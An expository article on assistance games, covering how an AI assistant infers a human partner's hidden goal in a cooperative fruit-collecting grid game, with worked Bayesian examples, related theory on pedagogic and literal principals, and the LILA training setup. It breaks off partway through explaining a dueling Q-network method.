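# Learning a human partner's goal in cooperative games with visual inputs

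## The task: learning a partner's goal by watching them play

In some cooperative games, two players share a score, but only one knows what earns points. The other has to work it out by watching the first player. Designers of artificial assistants face a larger version of this problem. A person may want something particular, such as the plates put in a certain cupboard, but would rather get on with the job than write a specification. Games are useful for studying this problem because they have an exact score and the experimenter can hide the goal from one player.

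Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, reduced the problem to collecting fruit on a five-by-five grid that holds ten lemons and plums in total. The two players move at the same time for ten steps, each going left, right, up or down, or staying put. A player collects a fruit by entering its cell, and the fruit then disappears. Only one kind of fruit is correct in each round. Each correct fruit collected adds 1 to both players' scores and each wrong one subtracts 1 from both, no matter who collects it.

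The player who knows which fruit counts is the *principal*: a person, or during training an artificial agent standing in for one. The *assistant* is the artificial player who doesn't know. Their common score is the *joint reward*. The players can't share a cell, and if both try to enter the same one, the principal gets it and the assistant stays where it was. (That is the rule in the paper's appendix. The instructions for human players cancel the person's move instead.)

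The assistant never receives the name of the goal fruit, the players cannot send each other messages, and the training program withholds the reward until the round is over. If the reward came sooner, the assistant could grab one lemon and infer the goal from the score. Instead, its best evidence is the principal's behavior, such as walking past a plum to reach a lemon.

### Policies, Q-values and memory

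A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation a player may be in. *Reinforcement learning* methods find a good policy by trial and error. A program plays, receives a number as reward, and changes its policy to favor actions that led to more reward. Many of these methods use *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action *a* in a situation *s* is the total reward a player can expect from taking *a* now and playing well afterwards. A player with accurate Q-values takes the action with the highest one.

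Q-learning, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses as the basis for the value-based methods he covers, corrects the estimates after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The reward just received is *r*, the new situation is *s′*, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. The step size α sets how much of each correction is applied, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later reward. Suppose the estimate for stepping onto a lemon is 0, the step gives a reward of 1, and the best estimate from the new cell is 2. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the term in brackets is 2.8 and the estimate rises to 1.4. Over many rounds, the estimates also rise for the earlier steps that lead to the fruit.

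When situations are given as images, there are far too many possible images for a table with one entry per situation. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes an image as input and outputs one Q-value per action.

Another difficulty is *partial observability*, which means that a player's observation doesn't fully determine the state of the game. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives the example of Pong, where a single frame shows the ball's position but not its velocity. Similarly, one image of the fruit game shows where the principal stands but not how it got there. Collected fruit vanishes, so an image from after the pickup doesn't show what the principal took. An assistant with no record of earlier steps therefore lacks most of the evidence about the principal's goal.

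A *recurrent network* keeps such a record by carrying a set of numbers from one step to the next and combining them with each new image, so that the numbers summarise what has happened so far. Hausknecht and Stone added a recurrent layer to a deep Q-network and fed it one frame at a time. It played well on a version of Pong that blanked each frame with probability one half. Individual units in the layer responded to events that no single frame contains, such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. But a network without recurrence that received the last ten frames together had the same history, and recurrence brought no systematic advantage on ordinary Atari games. A recurrent network is therefore one way to supply the memory that is required. Amato notes more generally that policies reacting only to the latest observation can be "arbitrarily worse" than policies that use the history.

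Woodward and colleagues tested this directly in an earlier version of their game, which used shapes instead of fruit. The assistant received a symbolic observation (a description of every cell, not an image), the goal was hidden, and the principal was an artificial agent. An assistant with memory contributed 1.3 of the pair's joint reward of 4.6. An assistant without memory moved 80% of the time but never collected an object, and the pair's reward of 4.1 was statistically no different from the 4.0 earned by a principal trained to play alone.

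Memory mattered less in a variant that penalized the principal 0.4 for every move. There, even the memoryless assistant collected 1.3 on average, compared with 3.2 for the one with memory. The principal's position probably gave some information about the goal, since both players start in the centre and the penalty gives the principal a reason to move only when the move is worth it.

### The game in symbols

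This setup is formally called a *cooperative partially observable Markov game*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the players' actions. The game is defined by the list ⟨S, {Aⁱ}, T, R, {Ωⁱ}, {Oⁱ}, γ, H⟩, where *i* runs over the players.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the fruit game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | both players' positions, the remaining fruit, and which fruit counts |
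| Aⁱ | the actions open to player *i* | left, right, up, down, stay |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | the rules for moving, collecting and colliding |
| R | the reward for a state and a pair of actions | +1 or −1 per fruit, the same for both players |
| Ωⁱ | the observations player *i* can receive | a colour image; for the principal, also a two-number code for the fruit |
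| Oⁱ | how the state produces player *i*'s observation | a camera centred on that player |
| γ | the discount on later reward | as in the Q-learning rule |
| H | the horizon, or length of a round | ten steps |

The players try to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on up to the horizon. Neither has access to T, R or Oⁱ as functions, so each has to learn what its actions do by playing. (Woodward and colleagues treat every combination of layout and target fruit as a separate game, but putting the target into the state is equivalent and easier to read.) The two players have the same actions and the same reward. They differ only in Ωⁱ and Oⁱ, apart from the collision rule, which is part of T and favours the principal.

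Amato defines the same kind of game as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), whose solution gives each player a local policy πⁱ that maps its own history of actions and observations to an action. Even if a player could receive only two different observations, a ten-step game would give it 1,023 possible histories. With five actions, that makes 5¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, a number with more than 700 digits. Finding the best pair exactly is intractable in general, so researchers train networks on sampled rounds instead. If both players could see the full state, including the goal, standard single-agent methods could handle the problem.

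Cooperative games in which the shared reward depends on a goal that only the human knows are called *assistance games*, and they have their own body of theory.

### Ways to convey a goal

In the fruit game, the human could tell the assistant the goal in one word, but the rules forbid this so that the assistant has to infer the goal from the human's behaviour. This kind of inference matters for household tasks, where the full wish is long and the person has never spelled it out.

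Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a common measure for the alternatives. They treat whatever a person does as a choice *c* from a set of options C, translate each option into the agent behaviour it stands for, written ψ(c), and assume that people pick better options more often:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over all options *c′* in C, and β measures how reliably the principal chooses well. The assistant then updates its belief about the reward *r* by Bayes' rule. Suppose the principal stands between a lemon and a plum, has only those two options, and steps onto the lemon. With β = 1, that step has probability 0.88 if lemons are the goal and 0.12 if plums are, so an assistant that began undecided now gives lemons a probability of 0.88. A second such choice raises it to 0.98. A step that serves both goals equally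 well leaves the belief unchanged. The formula is still in use, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching a robot off.

The most explicit option is to write a *reward function*, the scoring rule itself. One line is enough for lemons and plums, but a rule for a person's kitchen needs repeated rounds of adjustment, which Woodward and colleagues consider impractical for untrained users. The designer has also checked the rule only in some training environments, where many other rules would have led to similar behaviour, so Jeon and colleagues treat it as evidence about what the designer wants rather than a definitive statement of it.

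*Demonstrations* are informative because the person implicitly picks one course of action out of every possible one. Jeon and colleagues give the example of an agent crossing a room with a rug in it. A demonstration can show both that the person dislikes walking on the rug and that they care about reaching the destination, whereas comparing two paths that both reach it can show only the dislike. However, somebody has to do the task, including parts the agent may not have needed to see. People also demonstrate some parts of a task less carefully than others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a user who teaches a robot to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close it passes to a person, so the recorded movements mislead the robot about that distance.

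*Ratings and preferences* require less of the person, who scores a piece of behaviour, say from 1 to 10, or picks the better of two. One answer to a two-way comparison can convey at most one bit, although the fruit game has only one bit to learn. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. That order may not hold elsewhere. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained agents on six types of feedback in simulated locomotion, robot-arm and driving tasks and found that the best type varied by task. A program generated all of their feedback from the true reward, so the results show how informative the feedback was but not how much effort a person would need to give it.

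Merker and colleagues measured this effort with a standard workload questionnaire. Twelve people completed it after answering preference queries, and a separate group of twelve completed it after guiding a robot arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for the queries and 24.2 for the demonstrations, a difference that could easily be chance with groups this small. Without physical demand, the gap shrank to 20.1 against 22.7. Most of the difference therefore came from the physical work of moving the robot arm, which a demonstration given with arrow keys wouldn't require.

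The fruit game relies on *ordinary behaviour during the task*. The principal collects lemons because they score points, and reveals information about the goal as a by-product. Jeon and colleagues describe people as leaking information about what they want, and their examples from outside games include pushing a robot away and leaving a carpet so pristine that people must have been walking round it. In principle this takes the person no extra effort, and they can stop helping the assistant once they see that it has understood. Woodward and colleagues argue for the approach on these grounds (pointing at the right drawer may be enough, without unloading the whole dishwasher), though in their tests with people they measured score, not effort.

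The weakness of this approach is that the principal isn't trying to make their goal clear. The assistant has to guess which options the principal was choosing between, and it may guess wrong. Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent with a mistaken model of the person can learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### Seeing, inferring, coordinating

An assistant can fail at the fruit game for three reasons. It may misread the scene, mistaking a plum for a lemon or missing the principal's move. It may see the scene correctly but infer the wrong goal. Or it may know that lemons count but head for the same lemon as the principal, wasting steps the pair needed elsewhere. All three failures lower the joint reward, so you can't tell from the reward alone which one occurred.

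Separating the problems of perception, inference and coordination requires a comparison that removes one of them. In the shapes version, the assistant received symbolic observations, so it didn't have to interpret images. Woodward and colleagues also trained an assistant that knew the goal and so didn't have to infer it. That pair scored 4.9, compared with 4.6 when the assistant had to infer the goal, so not knowing the goal lowered the score by roughly 0.3. For the fruit game with human principals, they looked at the assistant's mistakes instead and found that it collected only the wrong fruit in 12% of rounds. In the remaining rounds, the pairs scored as well as the assistant did with its artificial training partner, which suggests that the weakness was in inference rather than coordination. With images, however, this count doesn't show whether the assistant misjudged the principal's goal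 or misperceived what the principal picked up.

With image inputs, the assistant must also learn to recognise what it sees. The symbolic version describes each cell with eight yes-or-no entries, 200 for the whole grid, and some of them directly encode the principal's position and the kind of object in a cell. The image version provides 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, none of which identifies an object on its own. The network has to learn what fruit and players look like from the same reward it uses to learn to play. The assistant doesn't receive the principal's actions either, so it has to infer each move by comparing successive images, even though the camera follows the assistant and the whole scene shifts whenever it moves. The method that had worked on symbolic grids collapsed in most training runs on images, but the fruit game also added collisions between the players,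 so the images may not be the only cause.

Recognition errors make the principal's goal harder to infer. In the earlier example, where the principal steps onto a lemon, an assistant that recognises fruit correctly nine times in ten should raise its belief in lemons to about 80% instead of 88%. If its recognition is no better than a coin toss, its belief should not change. The assistant can also miss evidence entirely, because it sees the whole grid only from the centre. Near one edge, it can miss a pickup at the other. According to the project page for *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, human participants and agents both saw the game through this overhead view, so people had the same restriction.

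Symbolic observations can also be restricted. In another of the shapes experiments, the assistant received symbolic observations of only the cells next to it, and it learned to walk alongside the principal until a move revealed the goal.

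## What theory says a goal-inferring assistant should do

An assistant that follows the principal until a move reveals the goal gives up steps in which it could have collected fruit. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much the next move is likely to reveal and how much fruit is left. With the theory of assistance games, the designer can calculate the answer if they can state how the principal behaves under each possible goal.

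### The principal as part of the environment

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, describe such games as *hidden-goal Markov decision processes*. Each round starts with a randomly chosen world state and goal *g*, and the principal and the assistant then take turns. The assistant observes the full state in symbolic form and all the principal's actions, but not *g*. The definition also includes the principal's policy π(a | s, g), the probability that the principal takes action *a* in state *s* when the goal is *g*. This policy "need not be optimal in any sense", so it can describe a clumsy person as well as an expert, but it must stay fixed throughout.

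With the principal's policy fixed, only the assistant has decisions left to make. If it knew the goal, the principal's next move would be a chance event with known probabilities, like the roll of a die, and the assistant would face an ordinary single-player problem. Since it doesn't know the goal, it faces one such problem per goal and can't tell which one it is in. That is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the single-player form of the game defined earlier, and the goal is the only hidden part of its state. Each move by the principal changes the assistant's belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

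b′(g) ∝ π(a | s, g) · b(g)

The assistant's best response is the policy that earns the most reward in this POMDP, and it needs only the current state and the belief. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) also treats the human as a fixed policy that depends on the goal. The reduction to a POMDP still works with images, which hide more of the state, and with a principal who adapts to the assistant, whose memory then becomes part of the hidden state.

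Fern and colleagues prove that the resulting problem is PSPACE-complete even when the principal is the only source of randomness, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for problems in that class. Their proof relies on a principal whose actions reveal practically nothing until the round is over, which they admit is unlike realistic assistance. Their result is much better for a restricted game in which the principal is competent alone, accepts any help that suits the goal, and loses nothing from help that doesn't. Each accepted piece of help earns a bonus of 1. In this game, an assistant that looks only one step ahead misses, on average, no more bonuses than the entropy of the goal distribution, which is one bit for two equally likely goals. The fruit game doesn't qualify, because a wrong fruit loses a point.

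In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for the best pair of policies for the principal and the assistant, rather than fixing the principal's policy in advance. They write the goal as a separate quantity θ, which only the principal observes. The shared reward for the principal's action aᴾ and the assistant's action aᴬ in state *s* is R(s, aᴾ, aᴬ; θ), and both players know the prior probability of each goal.

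Finding the best pair of policies is easier here than in a general cooperative game, because the goal is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. One can therefore imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see and, at every step, chooses an action for the assistant and a rule that maps each goal to an action for the principal. The coordinator's problem is again a POMDP, with one hidden state for every combination of world state and goal. So some optimal pair of policies depends only on the state and the assistant's belief (plus the goal, for the principal).

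With two goals and five moves per player, though, the coordinator chooses among 5² × 5 = 125 combinations at every step, and with ten goals it chooses among nearly 49 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cuts the running time exponentially by using the fact that the principal already knows everything. But a coordinator cannot program a person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the assumption that it can "clearly infeasible in reality". An assistant for real people needs the best response to how they actually behave, so it needs π.

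### When to stop watching

Suppose that lemons and plums are equally likely to be the goal. The principal steps towards the lemon side of the grid with probability 0.8 if lemons count and 0.3 if plums count, and given the goal, each step is independent of the others. The assistant knows these numbers and sees one step towards the lemon side. Its belief in lemons becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 8/11

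A lemon is then worth +1 with probability 8/11 and −1 with probability 3/11, or 5/11 on average. If the assistant watches one more step before choosing, there are two possibilities:

| Second step | Probability | Belief in lemons afterwards | Better choice | Expected reward per fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the lemon side | 73/110 | 64/73 | lemons | 55/73 |
| Away from it | 37/110 | 16/37 | plums | 5/37 |

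The probability of a second step towards the lemons is 8/11 × 0.8 + 3/11 × 0.3 = 73/110. Applying Bayes' rule again gives the assistant's belief after that step. Weighting the expected rewards after a step towards the lemons and a step away by their probabilities gives 55/110 + 5/110 = 6/11. Watching raises the average reward per fruit by 1/11, from 5/11 to 6/11. All of that gain comes from the case where the principal turns away and the assistant switches to plums. If the assistant had to stay with lemons whatever it saw, the average would still be 5/11.

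If waiting means collecting one fewer fruit, an assistant that could still collect *n* fruits of whichever kind it chooses expects 5n/11 if it starts now and 6(n − 1)/11 if it waits. Both equal 30/11 at six fruits. At seven, waiting gives 36/11 and starting now gives 35/11, so waiting is better only when the assistant could still collect more than six. This assumes equal numbers of lemons and plums within reach, no discounting, no competition from the principal for the same fruit, and no learning after the assistant chooses.

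With unequal numbers of the two kinds, a second look is worthwhile only if there are more than twelve fruits in total. The fruit game starts with ten, so under these assumptions a second look is never worthwhile there. The first look is worthwhile as soon as two fruits of each kind are available, because it raises the assistant's best average from 0 to 1/2 per fruit. If the principal's first step leads away from the lemons, the assistant assigns a probability of 7/9 to plums. No single further step can overturn that belief, so one more look has no value.

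The assumption that matters most is whether the assistant can keep learning while it acts. An assistant that can watch while it collects earns 5/11 on the next fruit and 6/11 on the ones after that, which is always better than waiting. Waiting makes sense when acting blocks the assistant's view or can't be undone.

A common shortcut, which planners call Q-MDP, averages each action's value over the possible goals as if the true goal would become known right after the next action, so it never takes an action just to learn the goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares it, in the puzzle game Doors, Keys & Gems, with an assistant that draws one goal at random from its belief and pursues that. When the fastest route to the most likely goal would have put another goal out of reach, averaging still kept both likely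 goals reachable, and the random draw was less safe. In the one puzzle where the inference was wrong, averaging failed and the random draw sometimes helped.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) also supports keeping goals reachable. It considers an assistant that will learn the true reward function at some later time. Until then, the assistant's best policy is to balance expected reward against its ability to pursue a range of other goals.

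### Why a principal may teach

So far we have assumed that the principal acts as though the assistant weren't there. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the usual way to infer a reward function from behaviour, also assumes this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that a well-informed principal should sometimes take the assistant into account when choosing actions.

The principal makes two office items, and then the assistant makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The principal can make two of one kind or one of each, and the assistant can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, a principal acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But an assistant that sees two staples learns only that θ is below one half, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9.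 If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the principal's items by 0.02 but raises the value of the assistant's by 4.1. Across both turns, making only staples is worth 92(1 − θ) and making equal numbers of each is worth 51, so equal numbers are better when θ is above 41/92 and, by symmetry, below 51/92.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a *literal* principal, who only pursues the goal, from a *pedagogic* principal, who chooses actions that also inform the assistant about the goal. A *literal* assistant expects a literal principal, and a *pragmatic* assistant expects a pedagogic one.

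A literal assistant and a pragmatic one can draw different conclusions from the same move. In one of Milli and Dragan's examples, the assistant knows that walking on pavement is always allowed and has to find out whether walking on grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal principal is equally likely to take either route, whereas a pedagogic one always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the principal takes the pavement, a literal assistant that started from even odds lowers its belief that grass is allowed to 0.25/0.75, or one third. A pragmatic assistant lowers it to zero, because a pedagogic principal would have crossed the grass.

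Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, work out what both players should do when each takes the other into account. Their principal picks an action with probability

P(aᴾ | s, b, aᴬ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴾ, aᴬ; θ))

This is the choice rule Jeon and colleagues use, with one change. The value Q now includes the help the principal can expect after the assistant updates its belief *b*. The principal therefore teaches only as much as improves the joint result. The definition is circular, since a move's value depends on how the assistant interprets it, and the right interpretation depends on the move's value. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step. At each step, they look for a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

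They tested this in a simulated kitchen. In the two-recipe version, salad needs spinach and soup doesn't, and the assistant starts out believing that the principal wants salad. On the second turn the principal waits. A pragmatic assistant infers soup, because a principal who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A literal assistant sees exactly the same actions and gets the recipe wrong. With four recipes, the pairs cooked the right meal this often:

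| How reliably the principal chooses well (β) | Literal pair | Pedagogic principal, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The assistant received symbolic states and didn't know the recipe. A program played the principal, following the same formula the assistant used to interpret it, so the right-hand column shows what teaching can achieve when the assistant's model of the human is exactly correct.

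Even then, the pair may need a convention. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. Swapping the colours would work equally well, as long as both sides expect it. People tend to match the colours, but the equations don't favour that pairing.

### Theory from July 2026: one exchange and many rounds

Working out step by step what a person and an assistant expect of each other takes too much computation to do while the person waits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which a single round of reasoning is enough. The method computes how a literal assistant would respond to a principal who acts alone, then how a principal who anticipates that assistant would act, and finally how an assistant should interpret that principal.

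In the paper's example, the principal and the assistant build a four-block structure, starting with two blocks already stacked. The "wide" target needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the "tall" target needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. ("Wide" and "tall" are descriptive labels for the paper's pictures.) The principal places one block, then the assistant places the other. Each correct block scores +1 and each wrong block scores −1.

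Suppose the principal wants the wide shape and the assistant gives it a probability of 1/4. The principal puts a block at the side. A principal who wanted the tall shape would have done that half the time, so a literal assistant raises its belief in the wide shape only to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375) = 0.4, and puts the last block on top. If the principal instead starts with the top, the assistant adds a block at the side. Either way, they build the tall shape. If the assistant's starting belief in the wide shape is below 1/3, nothing the principal does will get it built, and treating the principal as more rational doesn't help. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal assistant incorrigible in this case, meaning that the principal can't correct it by acting.

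A principal who anticipates this assistant has a reason to use a different first move for each shape. If the literal assistant chooses with some noise (β = 1), a principal who wants the tall shape can expect 1.76 points from starting on top and 1.20 from starting at the side. For the wide shape, the principal can expect −0.24 from the top and 0.80 from the side. A sufficiently rational principal therefore starts on top only for the tall shape and at the side only for the wide one. When the pragmatic assistant sees a block at the side, it infers that the principal wants the wide shape, whatever it believed before, and completes that shape.

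Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this procedure yields an optimal pair of policies when every goal has signalling actions that no other goal shares and using them does not reduce the reward. In such games, which they call *action-separable*, the procedure takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of action pairs. The proof covers the limit of perfectly rational players, and the only test is the computed block example, without images or people. The conditions are also narrow. Five moves can separate at most five goals in one step, and a detour made only to signal reduces the reward whenever steps are scarce, as they are in the fruit game. The assistant must also see the principal's move before it responds, but the two fruit collectors move at the same time.

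*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a very short exchange repeated over many rounds, *T* in total. In each round, the principal sees a goal and takes one action, and the assistant responds with one action. The assistant then sees the reward, which lies between 0 and 1, but never sees the goal. The goal can change from round to round, as long as the players' behaviour doesn't influence the sequence of goals.

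The principal's policy assigns an action to each goal, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each of the principal's actions. With two goals and five actions per player there are 5² × 5⁵ = 78,125 pairs of policies, and with ten goals there are about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure *assistance regret*, which is how far the reward falls short of a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned on the same goals. For the fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, they give algorithms whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

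The principal's algorithm computes a good pair of policies, plays its own half, and changes policy rarely. The assistant runs a separate learner for each action the principal can take, and each learner must quickly find the new best response after the principal changes policy. The proof bounds the total regret by the sum of the regret from the principal's planning and the regret from the assistant's adjustment, which grows with the number of policy changes. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the principal signal a new assistant policy through its actions, the regret rate improves to about T^(1/2), which is optimal apart from logarithmic factors.

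The assistant needs no model of the person, only its own actions, the principal's actions, and the reward. That is an advantage, but the principal has to know the reward function and run an optimization algorithm. A person might well keep to one policy for a long time, but it's much less plausible that they would choose it this way. The bound also describes growth rather than performance in sessions of realistic length. If its unstated constant is 1, a game with five actions per player needs more than 200 billion rounds before the bound guarantees a shortfall of less than one point per round, which is the most a round can earn. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, and they leave open what happens in long interactions with a single fixed goal, which is the situation inside a round of the fruit game.

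### When the human model is wrong

In the worked example, the assistant had the correct probabilities. Suppose instead that a person who wants plums steps towards the lemon side 60% of the time, rather than the 30% the assistant assumes, perhaps because the clearest path to the plums starts there. After one such step, the probability that the person wants lemons should be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) = 4/7, and a lemon is worth 1/7 on average. The assistant still calculates a probability of 8/11 and an average value of 5/11. After two such steps, it calculates an 88% probability that the person wants lemons, when the correct figure is 64%.

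More observation makes this worse. Under the assistant's model, each step towards the lemons multiplies the odds on lemons by 8/3, and each step away multiplies them by 2/7. If the person wants plums but takes six of ten steps towards the lemons, the assistant is then 71% sure of lemons. With the correct probabilities, it would be 26% sure. If the game goes on long enough at this rate, the assistant becomes practically certain of the wrong fruit. The same happens with anyone who wants plums but steps towards the lemons more than about 56% of the time. Guarantees that assume the right π do not cover this case.

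Milli and Dragan prove that a more sophisticated human model is, in one respect, the riskier choice. In any game with a shared reward, a literal assistant with a pedagogic principal does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant with a literal principal. The proof uses three comparisons. First, a pragmatic assistant is the best response to a pedagogic principal, so replacing it with a literal one can't help. Second, teaching a literal assistant is, by definition, at least as good as ignoring it. Third, a literal assistant is the best response to a literal principal, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't help.

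They then checked the ranking on demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment, who moved through a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or lose the player two points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others knew that a learner would watch and that the learner's points would count too. The inference program received the moves in symbolic form and had to pick the right one of eight reward functions. As the proof predicts, treating literal people as teachers hurt inference more than treating teachers as literal. More surprisingly, the program that assumed people were literal did slightly better even with those who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't significant. Milli and Dragan suspected that people vary in how much they teach and found some support for this, but estimating each person's tendency to teach made no difference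 to the results.

They also point out that a model can predict people better and still infer goals worse. Prediction improves when the model gets common moves right, including those that people make under every goal. But by Bayes' rule, inference depends on the ratios between a move's probabilities under different goals, and misjudging a few moves can make the inference worse.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more readily to what the person does, however accurate its model, and so leaves the person more control. In the block example, this holds for a principal who wants the wide shape, since a literal assistant will never build it. But if a quarter of targets are wide, as the assistant expects, the pragmatic assistant misreads half of the literal principals who want the tall shape. With literal principals, it therefore builds the right shape in 62.5%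 of rounds, compared with 75% for a literal assistant. With principals who teach, the figures are 100% and 75%. The pragmatic assistant therefore does better on average if more than a third of principals teach. The reply is right about control, but the value of that control depends on how people behave, which is what the objection was about.

Another response is to trust the evidence less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how optimal the assistant expected a simulated teacher to be, and the assistant did best at an intermediate setting. In the fruit example, an assistant could replace 0.8 and 0.3 with the more cautious 0.65 and 0.45. After the same ten steps, it would be 60% sure of lemons instead of 71%, so it would still favor the wrong fruit, but less confidently.

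The assistant can also learn the person's habits and biases. Fern and colleagues start by assuming that people are nearly rational, then update the policy π as they watch, so the user's habits gradually replace the default. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats a person's biases as hidden quantities alongside the reward and infers both during the task. In its simulations, an assistant that did this outperformed one that ignored biases. The designer still has to list the possible biases, and some can't be told apart from goals. If a person always steps towards the lemons first, whichever fruit counts, no model can infer the goal from those first steps.

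All of these replies assume that the principal knows the goal. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study people who are still learning what they like from the rewards they receive, and warn that methods which treat their choices as nearly optimal can fail. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) avoid inferring goals. Their assistant tries to increase the person's ability to control the environment, which suits tasks with too many possible goals to list. But in the fruit game, that objective alone would give the assistant no reason to pick lemons over plums.

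Only experiments can show how much a wrong model of the human hurts an assistant's performance with real people. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compares several human models in Minecraft.

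## Training an assistant with an artificial principal

If the designer can't supply the principal's policy π, an assistant can learn what to expect by playing a very large number of rounds with a partner who knows the goal. People can't play that many. Woodward and colleagues trained each of their fruit-game assistants on about four million rounds of ten steps, which would take a person 463 days without a break at one second per step. They therefore trained a second network to act as the principal, and replaced it with people only after training.

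### Who knows what during training

Woodward and colleagues published this framework, called LILA after the initials of the paper's title, at the AAAI conference in 2020. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program draws 100 tasks at random. A task fixes where the objects are and which kind counts.
2. The program clears both players' memories and has them play one round of each task. The artificial principal receives the goal as part of its observation, and the assistant doesn't. Each player acts at random 5% of the time, so that it also tries moves it currently rates poorly.
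3. After each round, the program compares the joint rewards with what the networks predicted and computes an error.
4. The program adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the total error, then draws 100 new tasks.

Like the delayed reward, these rules prevent shortcuts. The assistant can't simply learn to collect lemons because the goal changes from round to round, and its memory starts each round empty, so it can't reuse the last round's answer. It has to watch the principal, which shares the assistant's reward and so has a reason to make its behaviour informative.

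The networks' weights change only between rounds, over millions of rounds. Within a round, only the recurrent network's memory changes, so that memory has to hold everything the assistant learns about the current goal. This is a form of *meta-learning*, in which slow training produces a network that can learn a new goal within a few steps.

The players can communicate only by moving in the game. Earlier researchers had given their agents a separate channel for symbols, and the resulting codes were hard for people to interpret. Woodward and colleagues hoped that signals made of ordinary movements would be easier for a person to produce.

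In LILA, both policies change after every batch of 100 rounds, so each network has to adjust to a partner that is also adjusting. If the principal's policy were fixed, as in the model of Fern and colleagues, the assistant would be learning a best response to it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a guarantee for two learners that depends partly on the principal rarely changing policy, but LILA has no such guarantee.

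### Two ways to compute the error

For the games with symbolic observations, Woodward and colleagues gave each player its own recurrent Q-network, with no shared weights. They call this method MAIDRQN, for "multi-agent independent deep recurrent Q-network". It minimises

L = ½ Σ [ r + γ max Qⁱ(o′ⁱ, a′ⁱ, h′ⁱ) − Qⁱ(oⁱ, aⁱ, hⁱ) ]²

The sum runs over both players *i* and all steps of the round. The term in brackets is the correction from the Q-learning rule, with the player's observation *o* and history *h* in place of the state. The program treats the first two terms as a fixed target and changes only the estimate Qⁱ(oⁱ, aⁱ, hⁱ).

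Because *r* is the joint reward, the training signal contains a lot of noise that has nothing to do with the assistant's own choice. Suppose the assistant stands still while the principal may or may not step onto a lemon. The joint reward is 1 if the principal does and 0 if it doesn't, but the assistant's network has the same inputs in both cases, because the assistant can't see the move the principal is making at that moment. If both cases are equally common, the network's best estimate is ½, which is wrong by ½ every time. If the assistant collects a lemon itself, the reward is 1 or 2, and the best estimate of 1½ is again wrong by ½. On average, collecting still earns one point more than standing still.

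For images, Woodward and colleagues used a second method, MADDRQN, the "multi-agent dueling" version. It splits a Q-value into two parts. For a single player, the *value* of a situation is the Q-value of the best action there, and the *advantage* of an action is how far it falls short of that:

V(o, h) = max Q(o, a, h)

Adv(o, a, h) = Q(o, a, h) − V(o, h)

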